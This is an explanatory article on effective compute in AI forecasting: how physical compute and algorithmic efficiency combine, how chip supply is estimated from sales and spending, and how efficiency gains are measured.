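# Effective compute: how it links hardware supply to AI capability, and how it is measured

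## What is effective compute?

Effective compute is the amount of physical computation a developer uses for an AI system, multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the developer's methods use it. If one unit of computation in 2026 achieves what took ten units in 2020, each unit used in 2026 counts as ten. Forecasters use effective compute to link quantities that markets report, such as spending on data centres and sales of AI chips, to the things they want to predict, mainly what AI systems will be able to do and how widely people will use them.

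### Training, inference and scaling

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is how many FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Physical compute means the operations that machines perform, or the hardware capacity to perform them, with no adjustment for better methods.

A modern AI system is a neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turns an input such as a text or a photograph into an output. Developers find good parameter values by training the network on examples. The network processes each example (the forward pass), and the training software compares the output with the right answer and works back through the network to compute how each parameter should change (the backward pass). The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training compute, the physical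 compute used to train one model, is therefore about three times the FLOP of a forward pass, times the number of examples, times the number of runs through the data. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses this formula because most developers do not report a total.

The totals have grown fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 (2019) took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 (2020) about 3 × 10²³, and GPT-4 (2023) between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, reproduces these estimates.

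Inference means running the finished model to produce output. It needs only forward passes, so a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular model produces very many answers. Training and inference can compete for the same chips. Effective compute usually refers to training, as it does here unless otherwise noted.

Training compute matters because models improve with it in a regular way. The usual gauge of a language model during training is its loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as training compute rises over several orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a more detailed version in 2022, which Epoch AI built into a forecasting model the year after. With the constants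 renamed to avoid a clash with later symbols, it reads:

L = L₀ + a / N^0.34 + b / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, and L₀ the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes. A network with more parameters needs more operations per example, and more data means more examples, so a developer with more compute can raise N, D or both. Multiplying N by ten cuts the second term to about 46% of its previous value, and multiplying D by ten cuts the third to about 52%. Each further factor of ten brings the same proportional cut, so researchers plot compute on a logarithmic scale and discuss it in orders of magnitude.

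These regularities are known as scaling laws. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes them as highly predictive over a limited range of extrapolation and points to cases where simple scaling laws break down. A lower loss also does not necessarily mean that a model has gained a useful ability.

### The definition

Two developers with identical chips can get very different results if one of them has a better network design, a better training procedure or better data. Effective compute puts that difference into the same unit as the chips:

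E = A × C

C is physical compute. A is algorithmic efficiency, the training compute that a reference year's methods needed to reach a given capability divided by what current methods need. A equals 1 in the reference year. E is effective compute, the amount of compute the reference year's methods would have needed to match what current methods achieve with C.

The name "algorithmic" is a little misleading because A, as researchers usually measure it, also includes gains from better training data. Epoch AI prefers "software progress" for this reason in a newsletter post.

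When OpenAI presented its efficiency measurements in 2020, it compared compute to money, saying that compute in 2012 and compute in 2019 need an adjustment much like the one for inflation between dollars of different years. The comparison holds up well, although the direction is reversed, since a dollar buys less each year while a FLOP achieves more. An economist who adjusts for inflation has to name a base year and a basket of goods, and anyone who quotes effective compute likewise has to name a reference year and a capability.

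The definition can be shown on a graph with capability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis, where each step to the right is a factor of ten. With one set of methods, capability rises with compute along a line. A better method shifts the whole line to the left. If a level of capability that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP now takes 10²⁴, the multiplier A is 10, and the line has moved left by one step, the base-10 logarithm of A. A developer who still uses 10²⁵ FLOP now reaches a level of capability that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods, so the developer's effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP.

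On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication becomes addition, log E = log A + log C, so gains from better methods and more hardware can be measured on the same scale and added together.

All this works with a single value of A only if the old line and the new one are parallel, a condition that Epoch AI flags as an oversimplification. The algebra is short. Suppose that the removable part of the loss is k / C^α under the old methods and k′ / C^α under the new ones, with k′ smaller than k. Asking how much old-method compute matches a given new-method run gives

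A = (k / k′)^(1/α)

C has dropped out, so the gain is the same for a small run and an enormous one. (The exponent also explains why modest improvements can count for a lot. With an illustrative α of 0.05, a method that cuts the removable loss by 10% is worth about eight times the compute.) If the new methods change the steepness of the curve as well, from α to α′, the answer becomes

A = (k / k′)^(1/α) × C^(α′/α − 1)

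and C is back. The efficiency gain then depends on the size of the run, and a figure for A means little unless its author states the scale. Some important improvements do seem to behave this way.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer starts with a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its training compute grows 4x a year and its algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, with the starting year as the reference.

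| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute, C (FLOP) | 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Algorithmic efficiency, A | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Effective compute, E (reference-year FLOP) | 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.44 × 10²⁷ |

Effective compute grows 12x a year, or 144x in two years, and doubles in a little over three months. The 12x rate is the product of 4x and 3x, which are 0.60 and 0.48 orders of magnitude and add up to 1.08 a year.

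The inputs are close to published estimates. Genewein and colleagues put the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about 4x a year over the past decade. To estimate annual growth in effective compute, they multiply two hardware factors, 1.5x from cheaper computation and 2.5x from larger investment, by 3x for algorithms. The product is 11.25x, which they round down to 10x.

A is the least certain factor, so it limits how accurately the total can be estimated. The Epoch AI post gives a best guess for A of about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Multiplying that interval by the same 4x growth in physical compute gives a range of 8x to 200x a year for effective compute.

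### How the idea developed

The measure took roughly its present form at OpenAI in 2020, in Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 network whose results on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. They trained later designs only until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations each one took. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44x fewer operations than AlexNet, which means the compute required halved every 16 months. Moore's law, the old trend in chip improvement, would have given an 11x gain over the same period.

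Hernandez and Brown then combined the growth in physical compute with the gain in efficiency. The physical compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000x between 2012 and 2018, and the best design available in 2018 was 25x more efficient than AlexNet, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million times. They presented this as the more speculative part of their paper. They were comparing against 2012 models scaled up with more compute, the parameters and data to go with it, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a vast amount of compute, but nobody can observe that.

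In the same year Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that forecast when developers would be able to afford to train "transformative" AI. According to Epoch AI's visual guide to the report, she treated compute as the key bottleneck and as a concrete proxy for progress. She then adjusted for better algorithms. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this adjustment as how much better a FLOP in a later year is than a 2020 FLOP. Cotra discussed the OpenAI result in a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes at length, but she assumed slower progress, with compute requirements halving every two to three years up to a ceiling. One of her reasons, according to Epoch AI, was that researchers measure efficiency on benchmarks, where progress may be faster than elsewhere.

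Instead of using a single performance threshold, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to data on published image-recognition networks, with accuracy depending on a compute term and a data term. In the compute term, one coefficient measures how much accuracy depends on training compute, and another measures how much it improves each calendar year at fixed compute. Dividing the second by the first gives the growth rate of A. They estimate that better algorithms alone double effective compute about every nine months, with a 95% interval from under four months to about 25 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied a similar approach to text and found a similar rate.

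Earlier work mostly used effective compute to describe past progress. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) used it to measure how far away future abilities are. He defined it as "software * physical compute", with 2020 algorithms as the reference, and estimated how much more of it would be needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can perform only a fifth of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, and he thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

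Davidson's reference point also differs from OpenAI's, although both measures have the same name. He imagines 2020 experts who get two to five years to experiment with the larger amount of compute before they design the training run. This is close to the elite-team comparison that Hernandez and Brown gave up on. A 2020 team with years to adapt would presumably need less compute than an unchanged 2020 recipe, so Davidson's version should yield a smaller A for the same progress.

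Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness measures growth in effective compute by "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude. He estimated that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each add about half an order of magnitude a year. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, by his count, physical compute rose 3,000x to 10,000x and efficiency added one to two orders of magnitude, for a combined increase of 30,000x to 1,000,000x. He put changes that make a model more useful after its basic training, such as giving it tools or letting it reason step by step, in a separate category called "unhobbling". The 10x a year in Epoch AI's post, by contrast, is meant to cover all training compute, including the stages after basic training. Two estimates of growth in effective compute for the same year can therefore include different improvements.

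### Stating the reference year and the capability

A figure for effective compute needs a reference year, just as an inflation-adjusted price does. Hernandez and Brown count from 2012, Davidson counts from 2020, and the requirements in the Epoch AI forecasting model are in terms of 2023 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency, A, grows 3x a year, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 is 10²⁵ effective FLOP on a 2023 base and 2.7 × 10²⁶ on a 2020 base. Changing the base year rescales thresholds but doesn't affect growth rates. A forecaster who estimates what a future system would require with 2020 methods and compares it with effective compute counted from 2023 will be off by a factor of 27, which is about sixteen months of progress if effective compute grows 12x a year.

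The choice of capability makes a bigger difference, because A can differ between capabilities even over the same period. Hernandez and Brown found a 61x gain in machine translation over three years, when the Transformer overtook an earlier design. At their image-recognition rate, the gain over three years would have been less than 5x.

Even within one task, the rate at which the compute requirement falls also depends on the level of accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted model to estimate this rate for ImageNet. For a network that labels 60% of the images correctly, the requirement halves every 7.7 months, and for 88% it halves about every three weeks. I think the second figure mostly reflects how poorly suited the early methods are to reaching modern accuracy, rather than how fast anyone made discoveries.

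In the extreme case of this effect, the reference year's methods could not reach a capability with any amount of compute. A is then infinite, and effective compute is undefined. Hernandez and Brown anticipated this problem. They noted that scaling up an early game-playing system until it matched AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could easily have taken 1,000x the compute or more, and that some comparisons of this kind yield astronomical numbers without much meaning. Davidson avoids the problem by assuming that some amount of compute would have been enough with 2020 ideas, and that better software only reduces that amount.

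Distillation is another case that the definition fits poorly. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model reaches a given level of capability with much less compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. By the formula, that is a gain of more than 30x. But the gain depends on the larger model already existing, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into it. A developer whose best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train can use distillation to reproduce its abilities with less compute, but not to surpass them by using another 10²⁵ FLOP.

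### The other meaning: utilisation

Hardware engineers use "effective FLOP/s" in a different sense, to mean the speed a chip achieves on a real workload. This is lower than the peak speed on the chip's data sheet because the chip spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilisation. Erdil and Besiroglu often assume 0.3 where they have no better information, and Cotra's forecast uses about a third, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*.

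Utilisation is part of physical compute, C. A thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running for 100 days at a utilisation of 0.3, perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If engineers raise utilisation to 0.4, the same chips perform a third more operations in the same time. This increases physical compute without changing the number of operations needed to reach a given capability.

In practice, estimates of A can include gains that belong in C. Hernandez and Brown left utilisation out of their 44x estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that their estimate includes some gains from faster software libraries for chips, and that this is one reason it is higher. A forecaster who takes A from such a study and also assumes rising utilisation in C risks counting the same improvement twice.

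### From spending to deployment

Effective compute sits in the middle of a longer chain, and each link has its own conversion rate.

| Stage | Typical unit | What converts it into the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Dollars | Chip prices, and the share of budgets that goes to chips |
| Chips | Number of chips, weighted by speed | Utilisation and running time |
| Physical compute | FLOP | Allocation among training, research and inference; algorithmic efficiency |
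| Effective compute | Reference-year FLOP | The observed relation between scale and performance |
| Capability | Test scores, or the length of task a model can complete | The cost of inference, and customers' willingness to adopt |
| Deployment | Users, tasks, revenue | |

Davidson expresses effective compute in the largest training run as the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar, and dollars spent on the run. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of these three factors.

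Keeping the stages separate prevents gains at one from being mistaken for gains at another. Hernandez and Brown calculated that the FLOP needed to match ResNet-50, an image network from 2015, had fallen 10x. Meanwhile, entrants in DawnBench, a public contest in training models cheaply, had cut the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy 184x, from $2,323 to $12.60. The drop in cost reflects better chips, cheaper cloud services and higher utilisation as well as better algorithms. Treating the whole 184x as algorithmic efficiency and then multiplying it by hardware growth would badly overstate effective compute.

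Explaining gains in capability by growth in effective compute can be circular. Researchers infer A from what models can do with a given C, so saying that those models became more capable because effective compute rose only restates the observation. The claim is informative only if researchers estimate A from some tasks and years and use it to make predictions about others. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* starts from a forecast of progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute, which leaves open how much more capable those increases would make models.

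Deployment requires both a capable model, which comes from training, and physical compute for inference, which comes directly from the stock of chips. A chip shortage can therefore limit the use of AI systems even while the best model keeps improving.

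## How is the supply of physical compute counted?

Analysts estimate physical compute, the C in the formula for effective compute, from revenue, chip specifications and the size of data centres, because companies do not publish how many operations their chips perform.

### From dollars to operations

The calculation has two steps. The first turns spending into chips:

N = s × S / p

N is the number of chips, S is capital spending, s is the share of it that goes to chips, and p is the average price of a chip. The second step turns chips into operations:

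C = N × P × u × t

P is a chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, u is utilisation, and t is the running time in seconds.

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on a data centre and half of that goes to 100,000 chips at $25,000 each. If each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the cluster's peak is 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and at 40% utilisation it achieves 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A 100-day training run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so it uses about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

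The price and speed in this example are close to those of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Utilisation of 40% is also realistic, since Meta reported 38% to 43% for its Llama 3.1 405B model. But the estimate multiplies these factors together, so errors in them compound. Changing utilisation alone from 30% to 50% raises the total for the same run from 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

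Total computation depends as much on running time as on the number of chips. If the cluster ran at the same rate for a full year, it would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly four times as many as in the training run. The number of chips limits how much computation their owner can do, but most of that computation may go to research or serving customers.

### Counting the world's chips

To estimate the world's supply, a forecaster needs N for every large buyer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database covers five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that account for the large majority of capacity. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak, so a million of them count as about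 2.3 million H100e.

Nvidia reports revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, but it does not regularly report how many chips it sold. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Josh You, Somala and Edelman (2025) estimate the number by dividing the revenue among chip models, mostly using the company's remarks to investors, and then dividing each model's revenue by an estimated price. For the third quarter of 2025, for example, Epoch AI's resulting table lists about 541,000 B300 chips, worth $23.3 billion at $43,000 each. Each B300 counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), so the total is 1.37 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.16 to 1.61 million.

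One good outside check on the model comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300), excluding China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Hopper match is weaker evidence than it looks, because You and colleagues took Huang's figures into account when they set their Hopper prices. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, which is fairly close for a count worked out from revenue.

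The other designers need different methods. Google has mostly kept its TPUs for its own data centres, so the estimate starts with the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year, and its executives have said that custom processors make up 65% to 70% of its AI chip revenue. After subtracting what Meta, another customer, spent, You and colleagues attribute $7 billion to $7.5 billion to Google. They then estimate what each TPU costs to make and add Broadcom's profit to get its price. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

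For Amazon, the evidence comes mainly from two data centres that serve the AI developer Anthropic. Satellite images and company statements suggest that these hold about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. You et al. estimate that this is about half of all Trainium2 chips, and they are least confident in this estimate. For Huawei, they rely on outside analysts, whose counts of one chip model for 2024 range from 200,000 to 450,000.

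Most of the database's intervals have an upper bound about twice the lower bound. A change in assumptions can also shift an estimate considerably. In January 2026, the team revised its view of when Google had moved from one TPU generation to the next, which raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% but their estimated computing capacity by 36%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total above 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to January 2026 and reports that the hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* later credited Epoch AI with a figure of about 20 million AI chips. This figure probably counts physical chips, because the total in H100e would have passed 20 million by about April 2026 at recent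 growth rates.

All these totals are for chips delivered, including some that are not yet installed and some that owners have since retired. Epoch AI considers the error from retired chips small while sales grow so fast, since the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock.

### Two growth rates

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for the supply of AI chips, and both measure growth in sales. The older is 3.3x a year since 2022. Epoch AI describes it as growth in total capacity, but it is the slope of a line fitted to H100-equivalents sold per quarter, with a 90% interval from 2.7x to 4.1x. The newer, from October 2026, is 2.5x a year since 2024, which Epoch AI describes as growth in the capacity added each quarter.

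The two rates differ mainly because they cover different periods. Sales of computing capacity grew roughly 6x in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Nvidia had the H100 to meet it. A trend line that starts in 2022 includes that surge. An older Epoch AI series, which covers Nvidia alone and starts in 2019, shows growth of only 2.3x a year.

The 3.3x figure may also be slightly too high. Data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024, so the total jumps when they are added. Epoch AI expects this to have little effect because it estimates that the three companies made up less than 10% of production in early 2024. But in its table they account for about 25% of the H100-equivalents sold in the first quarter of that year, partly because Epoch AI spreads Amazon's annual total evenly over the quarters.

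Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of compute tripled in 2025 and that the compute added that year was 2.7x the amount added in 2024. The table below is calculated from these two estimates, with the stock at the end of 2024 set to 1. The last column also assumes that additions grow 2.5x in 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added during the year | 0.74 | 2 | 5 |
| Stock at year end | 1 | 3 | 8 |
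| Growth of the stock | 3.9x | 3x | 2.7x |

The stock's growth rate slows towards the growth rate of additions, because each year's additions are large compared with everything that came before. The latest estimate, which fits this pattern, is that the peak 8-bit capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6x between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

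For a forecast that starts in late 2026, 2.5x a year is therefore a better assumption than 3.3x, both for sales and for the stock. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI found that the evidence was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown might reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. More recent evidence against a slowdown comes from Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, which estimates Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, double the previous quarter's.

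### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

An H100-equivalent compares chips by one number from their data sheets, the peak rate of 8-bit operations. Chips also differ in which number formats they support, how much memory they have, how fast they can read it, and how quickly they exchange data with other chips.

Number formats are the easiest of these to correct for. A chip can usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit operations. The H100's peak is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8 bits and 10¹⁵, the figure used in the worked example, at 16 bits. Multiplying a count of H100-equivalents by the wrong peak makes the total wrong by a factor of two. The choice of format matters less when comparing chips, because most speed up by a similar factor with shorter numbers. Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations because it understands that the major developers now use them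 widely for both training and inference.

A bigger problem is that H100e doesn't count memory. The B200 and the B300 both count as 2.53 H100e, but the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory and costs around $6,000 more, so buyers evidently value something that the unit leaves out.

Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures capacity with an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps. According to the iXBT report, the model already holds 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request, so memory and the links between chips matter a great deal. On this index, a GB300 (a B300 in Nvidia's larger server system) has eight times the capacity of an H200, compared with about two and a half times on peak 8-bit operations.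 The world's capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6x in one year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6x. Blackwell chips supplied 73% of the capacity measured by the index and 50% of the 8-bit capacity.

Some critics conclude that a single unit based on FLOP will become more misleading as chip designs diverge. Groq's chips, for example, hold their working data in memory built into the processor instead of the separate high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia's chips depend on. Two chips with the same peak speed could do very different amounts of useful work, and a trend fitted to Nvidia's chips might not apply to the new designs.

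The objection is right about comparisons of chips, but it matters less for estimates of training compute, because the formula already accounts for the difference through utilisation, u. The error arises when a forecaster uses one value of u for every chip and every task. One value is a reasonable approximation for training on the large Nvidia and Google chips that make up most of the stock, but a poor one for long agentic tasks, as Li's figures show.

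A more detailed index does not fully solve the problem. Li's index is also calculated from specifications, and when Epoch AI tested it with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval from 4x to 6x. This is about twice the growth rate of chip sales since 2024. Developers have achieved this growth partly by using more chips in a single run and partly by running them for longer.

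Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in training compute for frontier models since 2018. The number of chips rose about 1.7x a year, the length of training runs 1.5x, and the speed of each chip 1.4x. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 42% of the growth, longer runs 32%, and faster chips 26%. Multiplied together, the three factors give 3.6x a year, less than the 5x above. The starting years differ, and the breakdown has no separate factor for utilisation or for a switch to shorter number formats, either of which could raise the total.

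Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim found a similar trend when they compiled data on more than 500 AI supercomputers for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5x a year. Heffernan attributes this to the number of chips and the speed per chip each growing 1.6x a year. The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of existing capacity, but it is less likely to miss the leading systems because they are the hardest to hide.

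Training runs cannot keep getting longer at this rate for many more years. If run length grew by 1.5x a year, a 100-day run would become a 338-day run after three years, and its chips and methods would be out of date by the time it finished. Once run length stops growing, training compute can grow only as fast as the cluster that a developer devotes to it. Developers can still raise the share of their chips that goes to training, and the largest sites have recently been growing faster than the total supply. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year.

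### What capital spending buys

Companies announce spending plans well before the chips arrive, so the plans offer an early but indirect measure of supply. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, from spring 2026, put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $750 billion for the year, three times the 2024 level. These five companies held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

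Much of this money pays for land, buildings, power equipment, cooling, servers and networks rather than chips. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is an extreme case. Epoch AI estimates its capital cost at $35 billion and its capacity at about 700,000 H100e. A million Trainium2 chips cost about $4 billion at the $4,000 per chip that You and colleagues assume. The chips therefore seem to be a small part of the cost, though the ratio is rough because the two estimates come from separate datasets.

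The money that does go to chips buys very different amounts of computing power, depending on the chip. The prices and H100e values in Epoch AI's data give the following:

| Chip | H100e per chip | Price | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | 0.15 | $12,000 | $80,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | $37,000 | $14,600 |
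| Nvidia B300 | 2.53 | $43,000 | $17,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.33 | $12,000 | $5,100 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | $4,000 | $5,900 |

Google and Amazon pay their suppliers far less for their own chips than Nvidia charges its customers, because Nvidia keeps a gross margin of about 75%. When a company moves part of its budget from Nvidia's chips to its own, the supply of compute rises even if total spending stays the same. Nvidia's H20 is expensive per unit of compute because Nvidia cut the chip's speed to comply with US export controls, and Chinese buyers had few alternatives.

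Epoch AI tracks average performance per dollar by dividing the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the amount spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Heffernan reports the latest figure, from August 2026, as a rise of about 49% a year since 2023. Part of this rise may come from changes in which chips people buy, because chips with larger sales count for more in the average.

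With this figure, spending can be converted into capacity:

growth in capacity = growth in spending × change in the chips' share × growth in performance per dollar

Capital spending that triples in two years grows about 1.73x a year. If the chips' share of that spending stays constant, multiplying by 1.49 gives 2.6x a year, close to the 2.5x that Epoch AI finds in chip sales. The agreement is partly luck, since the 2026 spending is only planned and the five companies are not the only buyers. But it shows that unadjusted spending would have greatly understated the growth in compute.

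Spending can also overstate growth in capacity when supply is short. Suppose a company spends 30% more, but chips fall from 50% to 45% of its budget and each unit of performance costs 10% more. Its new purchases then provide only about 6% more capacity than the previous year's. This kind of loss is plausible in 2026. The Hindustan Times article found that about 50 makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers and cooling equipment had raised their investment by only half since 2024, while the five cloud companies had tripled theirs. When buyers' budgets grow so much faster than their suppliers' factories, some of the extra money goes into higher prices.

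The budgets may also be limited. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected in June 2026 that the five companies' combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Further growth would then depend on borrowing, outside investors or cash reserves.

### Lead times and bottlenecks

The time between a decision to invest and a working cluster depends on the size of the project. A small developer can rent chips almost at once. A very large one may have to wait for a power plant or a chip factory. Epoch AI estimated the delays in 2025:

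| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Close to zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

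Build times vary a lot between projects. xAI completed the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site is expected to take four to five years.

Epoch AI derived a rule of thumb from these estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. Investors want to see returns at one scale before they pay for the next, so longer delays slow the whole sequence. A trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030 on a simple extrapolation, but around 2035 with the delays. The slowdown did not show up in 2025, when the world's stock of compute tripled. The argument may still hold for larger projects, since most of the longest lead times in the table are for investments of a size few companies had yet made.

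The main bottleneck in chip production also changes from year to year. An AI chip needs a processor, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and an advanced packaging process that joins them into one unit. Making more processors does not yield more finished chips if memory or packaging capacity is short. In a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Venkat Somala concluded that packaging and memory, not processors, limited production in 2025.

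By spring 2026 the shortage had spread. The three big memory makers had sold most of their supply for the year, and TSMC, which makes the majority of advanced AI processors, was running its most advanced factories at full capacity. TSMC's chief executive said a new factory takes two to three years. Ordinary processors were also becoming scarce because AI agents need more of them. According to a Morgan Stanley estimate in the Hindustan Times article, agentic systems use one ordinary processor for every AI chip, while chatbot-style systems use one for every twelve.

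Power limits where chips can run. An AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling need electricity too. A hundred thousand H100s at 700 watts each therefore need a site with about 140 megawatts. Local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025, by one count in the Hindustan Times article. In the same article, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis said there were too few chips to fill the data centres under construction, so chips were the tighter constraint overall at that point.

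A fixed limit on power also allows more compute over time, because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI has disclosed capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e, using the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year. Over the two years, power rose nine- to tenfold and computing capacity about 17-fold.

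### Training runs with no public figure

Chip counts have become more important because the training compute of the leading models is increasingly secret. Epoch AI's key findings, which have data up to the end of 2025, still list Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run. By November 2026, two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Neither company publishes the training compute of its leading models, or the number of parameters and amount of training data that outsiders could use to calculate it.

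By the formula at the start of this section, a site with 700,000 H100e running for 100 days at 40% utilisation and the H100's 16-bit speed would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations. That is almost five times the estimate for Grok 4, or about one year of growth at the 5x trend. Developers in 2026 therefore had access to enough hardware to stay on the trend, but it is not known whether any of them used that much for a single training run.

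Spending figures are not enough to determine C. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but this covers research and serving customers as well as training. Without a figure for C, a researcher who sees a better model in 2026 cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a larger training run and how much from better methods.

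## How is algorithmic efficiency measured, and how fast does it grow?

Algorithmic efficiency, A, is a comparison between two sets of methods, so estimating it takes at least two models. For each model, a researcher needs the training compute, a measure of capability and a release date. Recent models rarely come with all three. Compute figures are often missing, and most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) become too easy within a year or two, so old and new models seldom have scores on the same test.

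Researchers have used four methods to avoid these problems. Their central estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth for language models range from about 2x to 60x a year, partly because the methods measure different things.

### Retraining old and new methods side by side

The most direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to train one model with old methods and another with new ones, then count the operations each needs to reach the same result. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did something similar with SAT solvers, programs that search for a solution to a large set of logical conditions. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they ran 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so better algorithms had helped about as much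 as better chips over those twenty years.

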